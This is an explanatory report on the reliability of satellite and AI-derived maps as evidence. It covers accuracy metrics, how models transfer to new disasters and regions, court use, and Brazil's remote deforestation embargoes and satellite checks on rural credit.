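# AI-derived maps as evidence in contested decisions about land, disaster aid and conflict

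## How a satellite image becomes a map and a map becomes evidence

Satellite-derived maps are images of the ground that people or software have labelled with categories such as forest, cleared land, rice, intact building or destroyed building. Map makers call this labelling classification, and a label can apply to a pixel, a building or a farm plot. For decades, people used these maps mainly to measure things over large areas, such as how much forest a country had left. Governments, banks, insurers, aid agencies and courts now also use them in decisions about particular people, such as whether a farmer may plant a field or take out a loan, whether a family gets money after a storm, or whether an army destroyed a village.

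Some of these maps come from a trained model, meaning software that has derived its rules from labelled examples. Many others come from human interpreters, who study images on a screen and draw polygons, the outlines that mark a single clearing or farm on a digital map. Mixed methods are also common, with software proposing outlines and people correcting them. Public arguments often treat all of these maps as the work of AI. Interpreters make Prodes, the yearly deforestation map that Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) has produced since 1988. Specialists map the clearings from images and a senior auditor then reviews all of the mapping, according to INPE's *Nota sobre a acurácia dos dados Prodes* (2026).

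### From the sensor to a named person

Optical sensors record reflected sunlight, often including infrared light that the eye cannot see. Radar sensors send out their own signal and record the echo, so they work at night and through cloud, but reading the images takes training. Resolution is the size of the patch of ground that one pixel covers. *Earth observation technology's alignment with OHCHR indicators* (Rapach, Riccardi and Wheate, 2024), a University of Strathclyde review of satellite imagery in human rights work, gives a resolution of 20 centimetres for the sharpest commercial images and about 10 metres for free ones (the OHCHR is the UN's human rights office). At 10 metres, a small house is roughly one pixel. Images with a resolution of a metre or better cost $22.50 per square kilometre on average, so a series of them quickly becomes expensive.

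Some information is already missing at this stage. *Land cover and flood type govern the detection limits* (2026) reports that satellite flood maps are less accurate where dense vegetation or buildings hide the water. A satellite passes over a given place at intervals of a day to a month, so a pair of images usually shows that a building fell between two dates but almost never captures the collapse.

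To detect change, an analyst or a program lays an earlier image over a later one, and the two have to line up. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the report on a public damage-mapping contest, points out that a misalignment of a few metres is about the size of a building. With an error that large, the map shows the damage on the house next door.

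Before a model can learn to interpret satellite images, people have to label examples for it. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) cites disagreement of about 30% between expert interpreters in some satellite work. Random labelling errors partly cancel out in training, but systematic ones do not. If labellers regularly mistake thatched roofs for rubble, the model will make the same mistake across the whole map. Testing the model against a held-back share of the same labels will not reveal this, because those labels contain the same error.

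The model then computes a score for each pixel or building, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as "destroyed" or "cleared". A low threshold produces false positives, where the map marks something that is not there, while a high one produces false negatives, where it misses real cases. No threshold eliminates both, so whoever sets it is also deciding who should bear the errors, even if they are an engineer tuning software. The choice is harder with intermediate categories. In the contest that Chen and colleagues describe, the second-place team found that no single threshold worked for buildings that were damaged but still standing, because they can resemble either intact or destroyed ones.

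Most maps also leave out areas below a minimum size. *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices* (Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues, 2025), a protocol endorsed by a working group of the international Committee on Earth Observation Satellites, gives the example of a forest map with 30-metre pixels. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's definition of forest requires at least half a hectare, or 5.55 pixels, so a patch of trees must fill at least six pixels to be mapped as forest. A farmer's quarter-hectare grove would therefore be correctly mapped as non-forest under this definition, even though there are trees on the land.

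Human review, if there is any, comes next, and its value depends on what the reviewers look at. Reviewers who check only the places the model flagged can remove false positives, but they won't find the cases it missed. A reviewer working from the same blurred image as the model can add little.

The map so far shows only land and buildings. To see who is affected, an agency runs an overlay test, laying the map over property boundaries, addresses or a list of borrowers. The boundaries add errors of their own, and even a small error can implicate the wrong person. If the polygon for a clearing were off by one 30-metre pixel along a kilometre of fence, the overlay would show three hectares of clearing on the farm of a neighbour who cut nothing.

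The last step is the decision, which also depends on facts that no image contains, such as who cleared the land, whether they had a permit, and whether the damage was already there. At the International Court of Justice, Argentina accused a pulp mill on the River Uruguay of causing algal blooms and submitted a satellite image processed to make the algae visible. The court admitted the image, which had detected the algae correctly, and the dispute was about what had caused them. The image also showed high nutrient levels both before and after the mill opened. Rapach and colleagues attribute the failure of the claim to this, although one judge did find clear evidence that the mill had contributed.

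### What the accuracy figures mean

In a hypothetical city of 100,000 buildings, a bombardment has destroyed 2%. That share is the prevalence, or base rate, which is how common the thing sought is in the area mapped. A model flags 90% of the destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 5% of the intact ones.

| | Destroyed in fact | Intact in fact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as destroyed | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
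| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Overall accuracy is the share of all buildings that the map classifies correctly, here (1,800 + 93,100) / 100,000, or 94.9%. Recall is the share of destroyed buildings that the map flags, here 1,800 / 2,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged buildings that are actually destroyed, here 1,800 / 6,700, or about 27%. (Map makers call recall "producer's accuracy" and precision "user's accuracy".) So a map that is 94.9% accurate is wrong about nearly three out of four of the buildings it marks as destroyed, only because intact buildings are so numerous. The map wrongly flags 5% of the 98,000 intact buildings, or 4,900, and correctly flags 90% of the 2,000 destroyed ones, or 1,800.

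Overall accuracy is close to useless for judging maps of anything rare. A blank map that marked no buildings as destroyed would score 98%, better than the model. Tyukavina and colleagues give a real example from maps of surface water. Several global products had overall accuracies between 98% and 100%, but when testers looked only at places where errors are likely, such as shorelines and river banks, accuracy fell to between 74% and 89%. Legal disputes would also arise over the shoreline rather than the middle of a lake.

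A stricter threshold makes each flag more reliable but misses more destroyed buildings. If it lowers recall to 60% and false alarms to 0.5% of intact buildings, the map has 1,200 correct flags and 490 wrong ones, a precision of 71%, but it misses 800 destroyed buildings instead of 200. To reach 95% precision while still finding 90% of the destroyed buildings, the model could produce only about 95 false alarms among 98,000 intact buildings, or one in a thousand. Anyone relying on single flags for a rare event needs a false-alarm rate of about that order, and an accuracy of "over 90%" does not establish it.

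### How to find out how accurate a map is

Nobody can visit 100,000 buildings, so the figures have to come from a sample. *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (Olofsson, Foody and colleagues, 2014) is the standard guide. Its most important requirement is a probability sample, in which places are selected at random and every place has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Checking the sites that are easy to reach, or the ones people have complained about, does not qualify.

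Plain random selection wastes effort when the class of interest is rare. Of 1,000 buildings picked at random in the example, about 67 would be flagged and 20 destroyed. Checkers therefore usually use stratified random sampling, which divides the map into groups (strata), typically by map class, and draws a random sample from each. Suppose they take 500 flagged buildings and 500 unflagged ones, and find that 134 of the flagged buildings and one of the unflagged are destroyed. Pooling the results would give 633 correct labels out of 1,000, or 63%, which is wrong because flagged buildings make up half of the sample but only 6.7% of the city. Weighting each group by its true share gives the correct figure of about 95%.

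The same sample gives a better count of the damage than the map does. Counting every building the map flags as destroyed gives 6,700, while the weighted sample gives roughly 1,980, very close to the true 2,000. Tyukavina and colleagues therefore advise against reporting areas by counting a map's pixels, which is still common practice.

Recall is much harder to estimate reliably. In the example, the estimate depends on the one destroyed building found among 500 unflagged ones. Finding three would have lowered estimated recall from about 91% to 76%, and finding none would have raised it to 100%. Olofsson and colleagues therefore ask for confidence intervals with every figure, and careful testers put extra sample points where misses are likely. INPE's note describes such a design for the 2022 Amazon map, with 1,495 points spread over recent clearings, forest close to clearings and isolated forest.

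All of this assumes that the reference data are correct. These are the independent observations that checkers use to test the map, and they come from site visits or, more often, from people looking at sharper images. Tyukavina and colleagues avoid the term "ground truth" because even field surveys contain errors. Even a low error rate can greatly distort the results. If the checkers mislabeled one in fifty intact buildings as destroyed, they would add 1,960 false cases to the 2,000 real ones.

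Many published maps fall short of these standards. Tyukavina and colleagues complain that producers often describe their checks poorly and keep the reference data private, so outsiders cannot verify the figures. Some producers offer only a test on held-back training data, which measures the accuracy of the model rather than the map. Under the protocol, a map without a proper assessment is a prototype that nobody should use as a source of information. A landholder, an insurer or a judge who asks for the sample design and the confusion matrix (the table above, filled in from reference data) is asking only for the minimum that the field itself requires.

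### One plot, and places the model has not seen

Even a well-measured figure is an average over many places, and the person in the dispute owns only one of them. If the model in the example had the same recall and false-alarm rate everywhere, 92% of its flags would be right in a heavily shelled district where 40% of buildings are destroyed. In a quiet suburb where one building in a thousand is destroyed, fewer than 2% would be right. Neither is close to the city-wide figure of 27%. Real error rates also vary with cloud, viewing angle and the type of land. Tyukavina and colleagues recommend taking a fresh sample in the area that matters, but the result is still an average, over a smaller area.

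The model also gives a confidence score for every plot, but this score measures how clearly the plot resembles one class in the training data, which may come from somewhere else entirely. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used crop-mapping model that its developers had tuned on about 5,000 image samples from the United States, running it unchanged on 37 areas in 12 countries. Mean overall accuracy was 65% in the United States and 40% in Europe. When the image dates did not match the local growing season, accuracy fell sharply but confidence scores stayed high, and the model confidently mislabelled between 12% and 51% of each affected scene. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the reference in each region was another crop map with its own errors. Running the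 model repeatedly with random parts switched off, and measuring how much its answers varied, did detect the problem in all eight paired tests.

Programs that map damage also transfer poorly to new disasters. Chen and colleagues report a contest in which programs had to find each building, outline it and classify it as intact, damaged or destroyed, using an optical image taken before the disaster and a radar image taken after. The programs had trained on 14 past disasters, and the final round tested 46 teams on two new ones, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of the outlines with that of the damage classes. The team that did best on unseen images from the familiar disasters scored 0.513 on those and 0.069 on the new disasters, where the winning team scored 0.182. Every team with a score in both rounds did worse in the final,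 though two disasters are a small sample and the season and the sensors had changed too.

Part of the explanation is that damage looks different from one disaster to the next and the share of damaged buildings also changes, a distinction made in *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026). The disasters in the contest differed in both ways. Fire had destroyed 4,729 of the 7,321 buildings in the California scenes, whereas most buildings in the Jamaican scenes were damaged but still standing. A threshold that suits one event is wrong for the other, and the winning team gained much of its lead by adapting its programs, including their thresholds, to each new scene.

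Models also learn shortcuts, which makes their maps harder to explain to a court. *Shortcut Learning in Geospatial Foundation Model Embeddings for Cross-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) describes experiments in which the number of buildings in a scene, or general statistics about the disaster, were enough to predict damage in an area, while matching the correct "before" image to the "after" image helped only modestly. If a model supposedly compares two dates, much of its score may therefore come from something else. More powerful models can be worse in this respect. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025), the model that did best on the standard test did poorly on new disasters, where a simpler method beat it.

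A model's accuracy may depend on local conditions rather than on distance itself. The flood study mentioned above found that its model worked about equally well on any continent in open country under clear skies, but badly in forests and cities even when it had trained on similar ones. Kolluru and colleagues attribute much of the apparent drop in accuracy between continents to differences in timing. An objection to a map is therefore weak if it says only that the model comes from another country. It is stronger if it names a local condition that the test sample did not cover.

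### Lead, evidence or trigger

Whether a precision of 27% is good enough depends on how the flags are used. They are excellent as leads. Inspectors who visit the 6,700 flagged buildings instead of all 100,000 will find 90% of the destroyed ones for less than a tenth of the work, and a false positive means a wasted trip. Police Scotland has worked with the Strathclyde team on a tool of this kind. The tool uses thermal satellite images to suggest sites worth investigating, and its makers do not intend it as evidence in court, according to *Satellite Evidence in the Courtroom* (2026), an article by the European Space Agency (ESA), which co-funded the research.

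A flag can also be combined with other evidence. The model flags 90% of destroyed buildings and 5% of intact ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of destruction by 18. Without other evidence, a flag raises the probability of destruction from 2% to 27%. If a witness account or a photograph has already raised that probability to 50%, the same flag raises it to about 95%. This calculation holds only if the sources are independent. A second map made from the same image, or a witness who has seen the first map, adds much less.

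International courts have long used satellite images in this way. Rapach and colleagues sort the court uses into comparing images from different dates, analysing several wavelengths of light (as with the algae image), and checking images against testimony, surveys or records. The first is the simplest and most common. In the case against Ahmad Al Mahdi, the International Criminal Court had two images of a mausoleum taken three days apart, with the building standing in one and gone in the other. In *Georgia v. Russian Federation*, analysts from the UN's satellite centre compared images of the Nuli area of South Ossetia and counted 94 buildings as probably destroyed and 25 as severely damaged. Rapach and colleagues found no case in which anyone had challenged the method of comparing images itself, and they suspect that judges accept it because it takes no technical knowledge to follow.

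A judge loses that ease when a model reads the images. Instead of looking at two photographs and deciding whether the expert is right, the judge has several thousand machine labels and can check only a few. For the rest, the judge has to rely on an error rate, which depends on the sample behind it, the threshold and how closely this place resembles the training data. *Integrating AI in legal analysis of satellite imagery* (2025), by researchers at Strathclyde, argues that even modest false-positive rates can overstate what is on the ground and make evidence inadmissible or unconvincing. The 6,700 flags for 2,000 ruined buildings are an example. Rapach and colleagues call human counting slow and error-prone, especially when several people share the work, but courts know how to question a person about a count. ESA notes that there are no established precedents yet for AI-processed images. The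 Strathclyde team has tried running two versions of a model, one designed to limit false positives and the other to limit false negatives.

The remaining use is the automatic trigger, where a flag by itself blocks a loan, stops work on a piece of land or releases a payment. If the flags in the example released repair grants, 4,900 households would receive money for undamaged homes and 200 families with destroyed homes would get none. If they barred people from living in unsafe buildings, 4,900 households would have to leave sound ones. A trigger also tends to shift the burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if a fact is not shown. An inspector who treats a flag as a lead still has to show that the building is destroyed, but under an automatic trigger the household has to show that it is not, usually after the consequences have begun.

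## Brazil's embargoes on farms issued from satellite images

Brazil's federal environmental agency, IBAMA, can bar a farmer from using cleared land without sending an inspector to the site. It has issued these "remote embargoes" since 2016, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's government increased their use from 2023. One reason was a shortage of inspectors. Mongabay, an environmental news outlet, reported 750 inspectors for the whole country in one article and about 1,250 in a later one.

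Staff look for a clearing permit before they issue a remote embargo, so the process is not quite automatic. For the farmer it works much as if it were, because the order can already be in force when the farmer hears of it, and the farmer then has to get it lifted.

### From an alert to an embargo

The embargo process starts with a map of new clearings. People draw the two maps that matter most here, INPE's yearly Prodes map and DETER, a faster alert system that INPE set up in 2004. DETER's interpreters check satellite images of the whole Amazon biome every five days, outline the damage they see and sort it into seven types, including clear-cutting, logging and mining.

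*Beyond Alerts* (Rocha, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) compared DETER with several automated alert systems from 2020 to 2024. The automated systems now find much the same clear-cuts as DETER, about as quickly. They do worse on selective logging, the removal of individual trees. The software flags small, scattered gaps over several years, while DETER's interpreters outline the whole logged area. INPE designed DETER to raise very few false alarms, because each one can send a team into the forest for nothing. Most of the researchers work at INPE. They measured how closely the systems agree, not how accurate each one is.

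A DETER alert also doesn't establish that land was cleared illegally. In 2024 DETER flagged 38,150 square kilometres in the Amazon, while Prodes mapped only 8,078 as deforested. Burnt forest made up about 83% of the area DETER flagged, and most of it burned in wildfires during dry weather.

In September 2025, INPE launched a separate version of DETER that uses machine learning for natural grassland and savanna, which cover about a fifth of the Amazon biome, according to Agência Brasil's *Brazil has new system for daily monitoring of Amazon* (2025). So whether a person or a model produced a DETER alert depends on the vegetation.

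MapBiomas Alerta, a platform run by a network of Brazilian universities, non-profits and technology companies, combines human checks with automated mapping. It collects alerts from DETER, Prodes and eight other sources, some of them automated. Software removes duplicates, then trained analysts check each remaining alert in images with a resolution of 3.7 metres and discard false ones, such as those triggered by timber plantations or seasonal changes in vegetation. For each confirmed clearing, MapBiomas selects one image from before and one from after and collects samples of cleared and uncleared ground. A Random Forest, a program that takes a vote among many simple decision trees, uses those samples to draw a new outline of the clearing, which a supervisor audits before publication.

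This takes 30 to 90 days, and it cannot find clearings that all the source systems missed. MapBiomas also lays each outline over farm boundaries and publishes a report for every farm where the overlap exceeds 0.3 hectares. It does not judge whether the clearing was legal. If someone asks for a review and gives reasons, its staff check the alert again and correct or cancel it if it is wrong.

IBAMA decides whether a clearing was legal. It described its method in a technical note attached to *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA* (2026), a letter to the Senate from the environment ministry (Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima). IBAMA takes the clearings from Prodes and looks for permits in Sinaflor, the federal licensing database, and in state databases. It also overlays the clearings on the Rural Environmental Registry (CAR), in which landholders declare their own farm boundaries. Mongabay describes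 agents also acting on DETER alerts, which would make sense for fresh clearings.

Checking for a permit matters more in some regions than in others. According to MapBiomas' *Relatório Anual do Desmatamento no Brasil* (2026), 1.3% of the area cleared between 2019 and 2025 in the Amazon state of Pará overlapped with a permit, compared with 68.6% in Tocantins, further east. Even if every outline were perfect, a clearing on the map would therefore be strong evidence of an offence in Pará but weak evidence in Tocantins.

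If IBAMA finds no permit, it issues the embargo. A 2024 decree also lets it issue a single order for a group of polygons if they involve the same type of offence. IBAMA has grouped polygons by municipality and announced the collective embargoes in public notices. It puts the exact outlines online, where banks and meat packers can look them up.

Banks cannot lend for the embargoed area, and slaughterhouses and grain traders may stop buying from the farm. Legally, the embargo covers only the cleared polygon, but the ministry acknowledges in its letter that the embargo can affect the farm's credit if the clearing is large, the farm is small or the bank is cautious. Farm loans also go through a separate satellite check, whether or not there is an embargo.

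Jair Schmitt, IBAMA's director of environmental protection, told Mongabay that the agency issues about 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, covering some 500,000 hectares, and that about half are issued remotely. An inspector in the field averages two embargoes a day, at about 50 reais ($10) per hectare. Remote work produces up to ten a day, at 3.54 reais per hectare. For an embargo of 125 hectares, the average implied by those totals, the cost is about 440 reais remotely and 6,250 in the field. These figures exclude the farmer's losses from a mistaken embargo. Another count reported by Mongabay suggests a lower annual total. From January to September 2025, IBAMA issued 3,520 embargoes for deforestation nationwide, 60% of them in the Amazon, a rate of about 2,800 a year there.

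### The Altamira orders

In 2025 IBAMA used a collective embargo in Altamira, a huge municipality in Pará that had long been among the places in Brazil with the most forest clearing. According to Mongabay's *Brazil antideforestation operation blacklists more than 500 farms in the Amazon*, the embargo covered 544 properties and the order named 615 ranchers and farmers. Presumably some properties have more than one holder. Most of the land lies near the district of Castelo dos Sonhos, in a region where several environmental defenders have been murdered, which is one reason to avoid sending inspectors.

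The order gave the ranchers until June 6 to remove all livestock. Selling or moving a herd is hard to undo, so the deadline may matter more to a rancher than the chance to appeal later.

In May 2025 politicians and agribusiness representatives from Pará travelled to Brasília to protest. The state's governor, Helder Barbalho, asked IBAMA for 30 more days for farmers to show their clearing permits, according to Agência Pará, the state government's news service. His request covered notices in Altamira and six other municipalities. The request implies that some farmers held valid permits that IBAMA had not found in the databases, although it does not show how many.

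According to IBAMA's technical note, collective embargoes cover just under 58,000 hectares on 3,830 properties in five Amazon states. That is about 15 hectares per property, far less than the 125-hectare average for all Amazon embargoes. Boundary errors matter more on areas this small. A one-pixel error along a kilometre of fence can add three hectares, a fifth of the average area under collective embargo per property.

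IBAMA argues that its targeting is precise because the collective orders reached fewer than 2% of registered properties in Acre and fewer than 0.5% in Pará. These percentages show that few farms are under embargo, but any number of those farms could have been embargoed by mistake.

### A hearing before the order or after it

The collective orders led the Senate's agriculture committee to set up a subcommittee, which held two public hearings and visited the state of Rondônia, according to its final report. The main complaint was that IBAMA had embargoed thousands of farms by public notice, without notifying each farmer or hearing a defence first. According to a statement at a Senate hearing, IBAMA had also often relied on satellite data without a field check or proof of who had cleared the land. The subcommittee recommended that IBAMA identify what each person did, give them valid notice before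 an embargo, and use public notices only in exceptional cases.

This objection is serious because a farmer with a permit could settle the matter by sending in one document. Under the present system, the farmer may lose the loan before anyone asks for that document.

IBAMA replies that an embargo is a precaution, not a penalty, and stops the damage while the agency works out who is responsible. INPE's maps show thousands of new clearings every year, and if IBAMA had to complete a separate procedure for each one before embargoing it, offenders would have time to remove the timber and plant pasture. The farmer can respond afterwards with documents, photographs or expert reports, and can dispute the outline or argue that someone else did the clearing. IBAMA then separates that farm from the collective order and judges it individually before issuing any fine.

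The distinction between precaution and penalty is weaker than IBAMA suggests, because its own note also calls the economic effect of embargoes a legitimate and necessary disincentive. Wallace Lopes, who represents the association of federal environmental agents, told Mongabay that offenders usually pay less than 5% of the value of their fines. He said the precautionary measures trouble them more, because those take effect at once. If embargoes harm farmers more than fines do, a hearing held after the embargo but before the fine protects them mainly from the smaller harm.

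A farmer who proves at the later hearing that a previous owner cut the trees should escape the fine but may still be unable to use the land. IBAMA holds that the duty to restore cleared land passes to new owners, even if they did not cause the damage. As a precautionary measure, an embargo needs no proof of fault and stays in force until it has served its purpose.

IBAMA's argument from urgency is strongest for fresh clearings, because a few weeks' warning could be enough time to sow grass and bring in cattle. It is weaker for clearings identified from Prodes, a yearly map that can show land cleared many months earlier. IBAMA's lawyers also approve embargoes over old damage, to let the forest grow back. In those cases, giving an identified farmer a few weeks to produce a permit would probably do the forest little harm.

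A prior hearing would not help, however, where nobody knows who holds the land, as is common on invaded public land in the Amazon. IBAMA would have no one to notify, and making it wait would reward occupiers who concealed their identity.

### How often the embargoes are wrong

The most useful figures would be the share of remote embargoes that IBAMA later lifts as mistakes and how long each farmer waited for the correction. The accuracy of the underlying map is a partial substitute. IBAMA cites an overall accuracy of 94.5% for Prodes, from a study of one state, Mato Grosso, in 2014. INPE reports 98.8% for its 2022 Amazon map. New clearings are rare in any one year, so, as with the map of destroyed buildings, overall accuracy reveals little about how reliably the map identifies them.

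More usefully, IBAMA's note also reports that 1.5% of clearings were wrongly included and 7% were missed. If 1.5% of the 3,830 properties in the collective orders were listed for a clearing that did not exist, that would be about 57 farms. This is a rough guess, since the error rate may differ for small clearings and in other states and years.

Anyone can ask INPE to review a Prodes polygon. By 2024, people had contested 683 of the 6.5 million polygons mapped since 2001. INPE removed 17 of the contested polygons (2.48%), changed the date of 43% and left 26% as they were. INPE presents the small number of complaints as a sign of quality, but people have little reason to contest a polygon that doesn't affect them, and many of the polygons were mapped before remote embargoes began.

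The corrected dates are more informative. In those cases the land had been cleared, but INPE assigned the clearing to the wrong period. The date can decide a dispute about whether a permit was valid at the time or who held the land.

Mistakes in the later steps are therefore probably more common than false detections of clearing. For example, a permit may be missing from a database, or an owner may have drawn the farm's boundary in the wrong place.

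 No accuracy test of Prodes would catch either.

The time needed to lift a mistaken embargo can be unpredictable. In Rondônia, for instance, no rule sets a time limit, and the wait depends on the complexity of the case, the farmer's documents and any inspections.

Federal prosecutors have also based lawsuits on satellite images. Under the Amazônia Protege programme, which began in 2017, they seek compensation for large clearings shown on the Prodes map without visiting the site, and sometimes without knowing who cleared the land. Many early suits failed because prosecutors had not identified a defendant. In 2020 the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most questions of federal law, allowed such a suit to go ahead, with a public notice to summon the unknown defendant. This helps prosecutors start a case, but they still need to find someone who can pay the compensation.

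The Supreme Court has added a different pressure by ordering the government to plan against fires in the Amazon and the Pantanal wetlands. The resulting plan set IBAMA a target of 300,000 embargoed hectares for 2025. The target gives the agency an incentive to issue embargoes whether or not they are right, and issuing them remotely is the cheapest way to reach it.

### Whether embargoes reduce clearing

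Clearing in the Amazon has fallen steeply since the government expanded remote embargoes. MapBiomas recorded about 1.25 million cleared hectares in 2022 and 289,000 in 2025. According to a presentation by INPE's Almeida (2026), DETER's alerts for the year to July 2026 covered 2,874 square kilometres, 37% less than the year before and the lowest in the series. Márcio Astrini of the Climate Observatory, a network of Brazilian non-profits, credits the embargoes for the decline.

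The timing is consistent with the collective orders having reduced clearing, but other factors may have contributed. IBAMA was also seizing and destroying machinery, and clearing fell in places that the orders did not cover. In the Caatinga, the dry forest of the north-east, clearing fell by 26% in 2025, slightly more than in the Amazon.

Comparing the five states in IBAMA's note with MapBiomas' figures gives a somewhat better test.

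| State | Properties under collective embargo | Share of registered properties | Change in cleared area, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acre | 1,033 | 1.96% | −44% |
| Pará | 1,636 | 0.49% | −40% |
| Rondônia | 819 | 0.48% | −25% |
| Amazonas | 314 | 0.34% | −15% |
| Mato Grosso | 28 | 0.01% | +8% |

Across the five states, clearing fell more where a larger share of properties was under embargo. Effective deterrence would produce this pattern, but five states is a very small sample. IBAMA chose its targets mainly from an official list of municipalities with a lot of clearing, and unusually high figures tend to fall even without intervention. In Acre, for example, clearing had risen by 31% the year before. Mato Grosso also includes large areas outside the Amazon biome.

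The municipal figures are also mixed. Clearing fell by 59% in Altamira, much more than the average for Pará, but by only 34% in São Félix do Xingu, which also had a collective notice. Embargoes probably deter some clearing, since they make the land harder to profit from, but these figures cannot show how much. A better study would compare municipalities just above and just below the thresholds for the official list, such as 80 square kilometres of clearing in a year.

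### The bill against remote embargoes

A bill by Lucio Mosquini, a federal deputy from Rondônia, would end or sharply restrict embargoes issued from satellite images. Mongabay has described the bill's terms in two ways. Before the vote, it wrote that IBAMA would have to notify the farmer and allow a defence before an embargo took effect. In its report on the vote, it wrote that officials could act immediately only if they confirmed the clearing on the ground.

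A prior hearing would meet the owners' main objection but cause some delay. A compulsory site visit would be far more expensive and often unhelpful, because an inspector in a cleared field cannot see whether there was a permit. It would also be dangerous. In March 2025, about 30 people ambushed five agents during an operation against illegal logging in Amazonas.

Marina Silva, a former environment minister who now sits in the Chamber, compared the bill to a rule that speeding fines based on radar count only if an officer issues them in person. Her comparison is a good argument against requiring site visits but a weaker one against requiring a hearing, since drivers can normally contest a fine before paying it.

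Schmitt said the bill could jeopardise about 70% of IBAMA's actions in the Amazon. That is more than the share of embargoes IBAMA issues remotely, which is half, probably because the bill also covers other precautionary measures, such as seizing machinery.

The bill is not law. Only the Chamber passed it on May 20, 2026, although Mongabay reported that Congress had. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2025), the official record, shows that the Senate received it on June 9. On August 10 the Senate sent it first to the constitution and justice committee and then to the environment committee. Senator Jaques Wagner has been its rapporteur on the first committee since August 18, and there is no sign that the Senate has voted on it.

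The Senate has moved faster on a separate bill that sets rules for bringing embargoed farms back into compliance, approving it on September 2 and sending it to the Chamber, according to Senado Notícias' *Vai à Câmara projeto que facilita desembargo de área com infração ambiental* (2026). A third bill, on AI in environmental protection, would require human supervision of decisions with legal effect, according to Senado Notícias' *Avança projeto que prevê uso de IA e drones na proteção ambiental* (2026). That requirement alone would change little for embargoes based on Prodes, because people already draw the maps and issue the orders.

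## Satellite checks on farm loans and on exports to the European Union

IBAMA embargoes only the farms it selects, but Brazil's National Monetary Council has approved a satellite check on every farm that applies for rural credit, the regulated and often subsidised lending that finances much of Brazilian agriculture. Before making a loan, a bank must check whether Prodes shows native vegetation cleared on the farm after 31 July 2019. If the cleared area exceeds a threshold, the farmer must provide documents that account for the clearing to get the loan. The European Union has adopted a similar test for coffee, cocoa, soya, beef and some other goods sold in its market.

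Between 2019 and 2025, about 15% of Brazil's public rural credit went to farms with alerts for clearing or degraded vegetation, according to a MapBiomas count reported in *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* (Cardoso, 2026). These 831,000 loans were worth 92.4 billion reais. Some of the farmers presumably had permits, so the new check would have stopped a smaller share.

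The council first set the start of the check for 2 January 2026. Two weeks before that date, it moved the start to 1 April 2026 for farms larger than four fiscal modules and to 4 January 2027 for the rest. A fiscal module is a unit of land that varies by municipality, from 5 to 110 hectares. The check applied to the larger farms for about six weeks. On 12 May, Banco Central do Brasil's *CMN Resolution No. 5,303* (2026) postponed it to 4 January 2027 for farms above 15 modules, 1 July 2027 for those between 4 and 15, and 3 January 2028 for the smallest. As of early December 2026, no bank has to run the check, though banks may still consult the map.

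### From the Prodes map to the bank's list

Banks consult a list prepared by the environment ministry rather than interpreting images themselves. The *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia*, from the Ministério do Meio Ambiente, explains the method used for the April start. The ministry overlays Prodes polygons dated after 31 July 2019 on farm boundaries from the CAR. It adds up the cleared area inside each farm across all the years and lists the farm if the total exceeds the limit for its biome: 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, 5 in the Cerrado savanna and the Pantanal, and 2 in the Atlantic Forest, the Caatinga and the Pampa grasslands. A farm that straddles two biomes gets the higher limit. A farm whose CAR entry is suspended or cancelled goes on the list for any amount of clearing.

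The Amazon limit dates from 1988, when INPE's interpreters traced clearings over printed images at a scale of 1:250,000 and could map nothing smaller than one square millimetre, or 6.25 hectares on the ground. INPE has kept that minimum so that its yearly figures stay comparable. It now also maps Amazon forest clearings of 1 to 6.25 hectares, but it stores them in a separate file and advises against using them to judge a farm. A farmer can therefore make four separate 5-hectare clearings in Amazon forest, 20 hectares in total, and stay off the list. In the Cerrado, where Prodes maps clearings of one hectare or more, six one-hectare clearings are enough to put a farm on the list.

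Ministério da Fazenda's *Voto 82/2025–CMN* (2025), the proposal on which the council voted in December 2025, describes these limits as transitional and explains why the council wanted to start with large farms. Researchers at ESALQ, the University of São Paulo's agricultural college, found in an overlay test that 85% of the farms the check could block were smaller than four fiscal modules, but that those farms accounted for only 33% of the clearing. On average, the larger farms in this group had therefore cleared more than eleven times as much land as the smaller ones. This is a good reason to give small farmers more time, but it does not explain why in May the council postponed the check for the largest farms too.

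The ministry compiles the list without searching for permits, although IBAMA does search for them before an embargo. The ministry warns in its note that an overlap creates no presumption of illegality, but the farmer still gets no loan until the bank receives the papers. In Tocantins, where permits cover more than two thirds of the cleared area, many of the farmers on such a list have probably broken no law. A search is feasible, since the ESALQ researchers compared the clearings with IBAMA's permit data. Ministério da Fazenda cautions that this data misses some permits issued by the states, but even an incomplete search would spare many lawful farmers the wait.

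Land-reform settlements and traditional communities raise a different problem. The CAR often records a whole settlement as one outline, so the overlay cannot show which family cut the trees. The ministry left both groups off its first list, and the May resolution gives collectively registered land until January 2028. After that, if the method stays the same, a single seven-hectare clearing in an Amazon settlement could hold up the loans of every family there.

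### Who draws Prodes

Prodes relied entirely on human interpretation until 2022, according to INPE's guide to using the map for checks on farms, *O uso dos dados do Prodes para avaliar a conformidade ambiental* (Almeida, Amaral and colleagues, 2026). An interpreter compares the current image with images from the previous two years and outlines areas where native vegetation has disappeared, judging by changes in colour, tone, texture and shape. INPE is now working to add AI to the mapping and detection, though its accuracy note of March 2026 still describes a map made by people.

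People usually draw the polygons, so a farmer who tells the bank that an AI drew one wrongly would probably be mistaken. Only the overlay is automated, with software cutting the polygons along the farm boundary and adding up the pieces.

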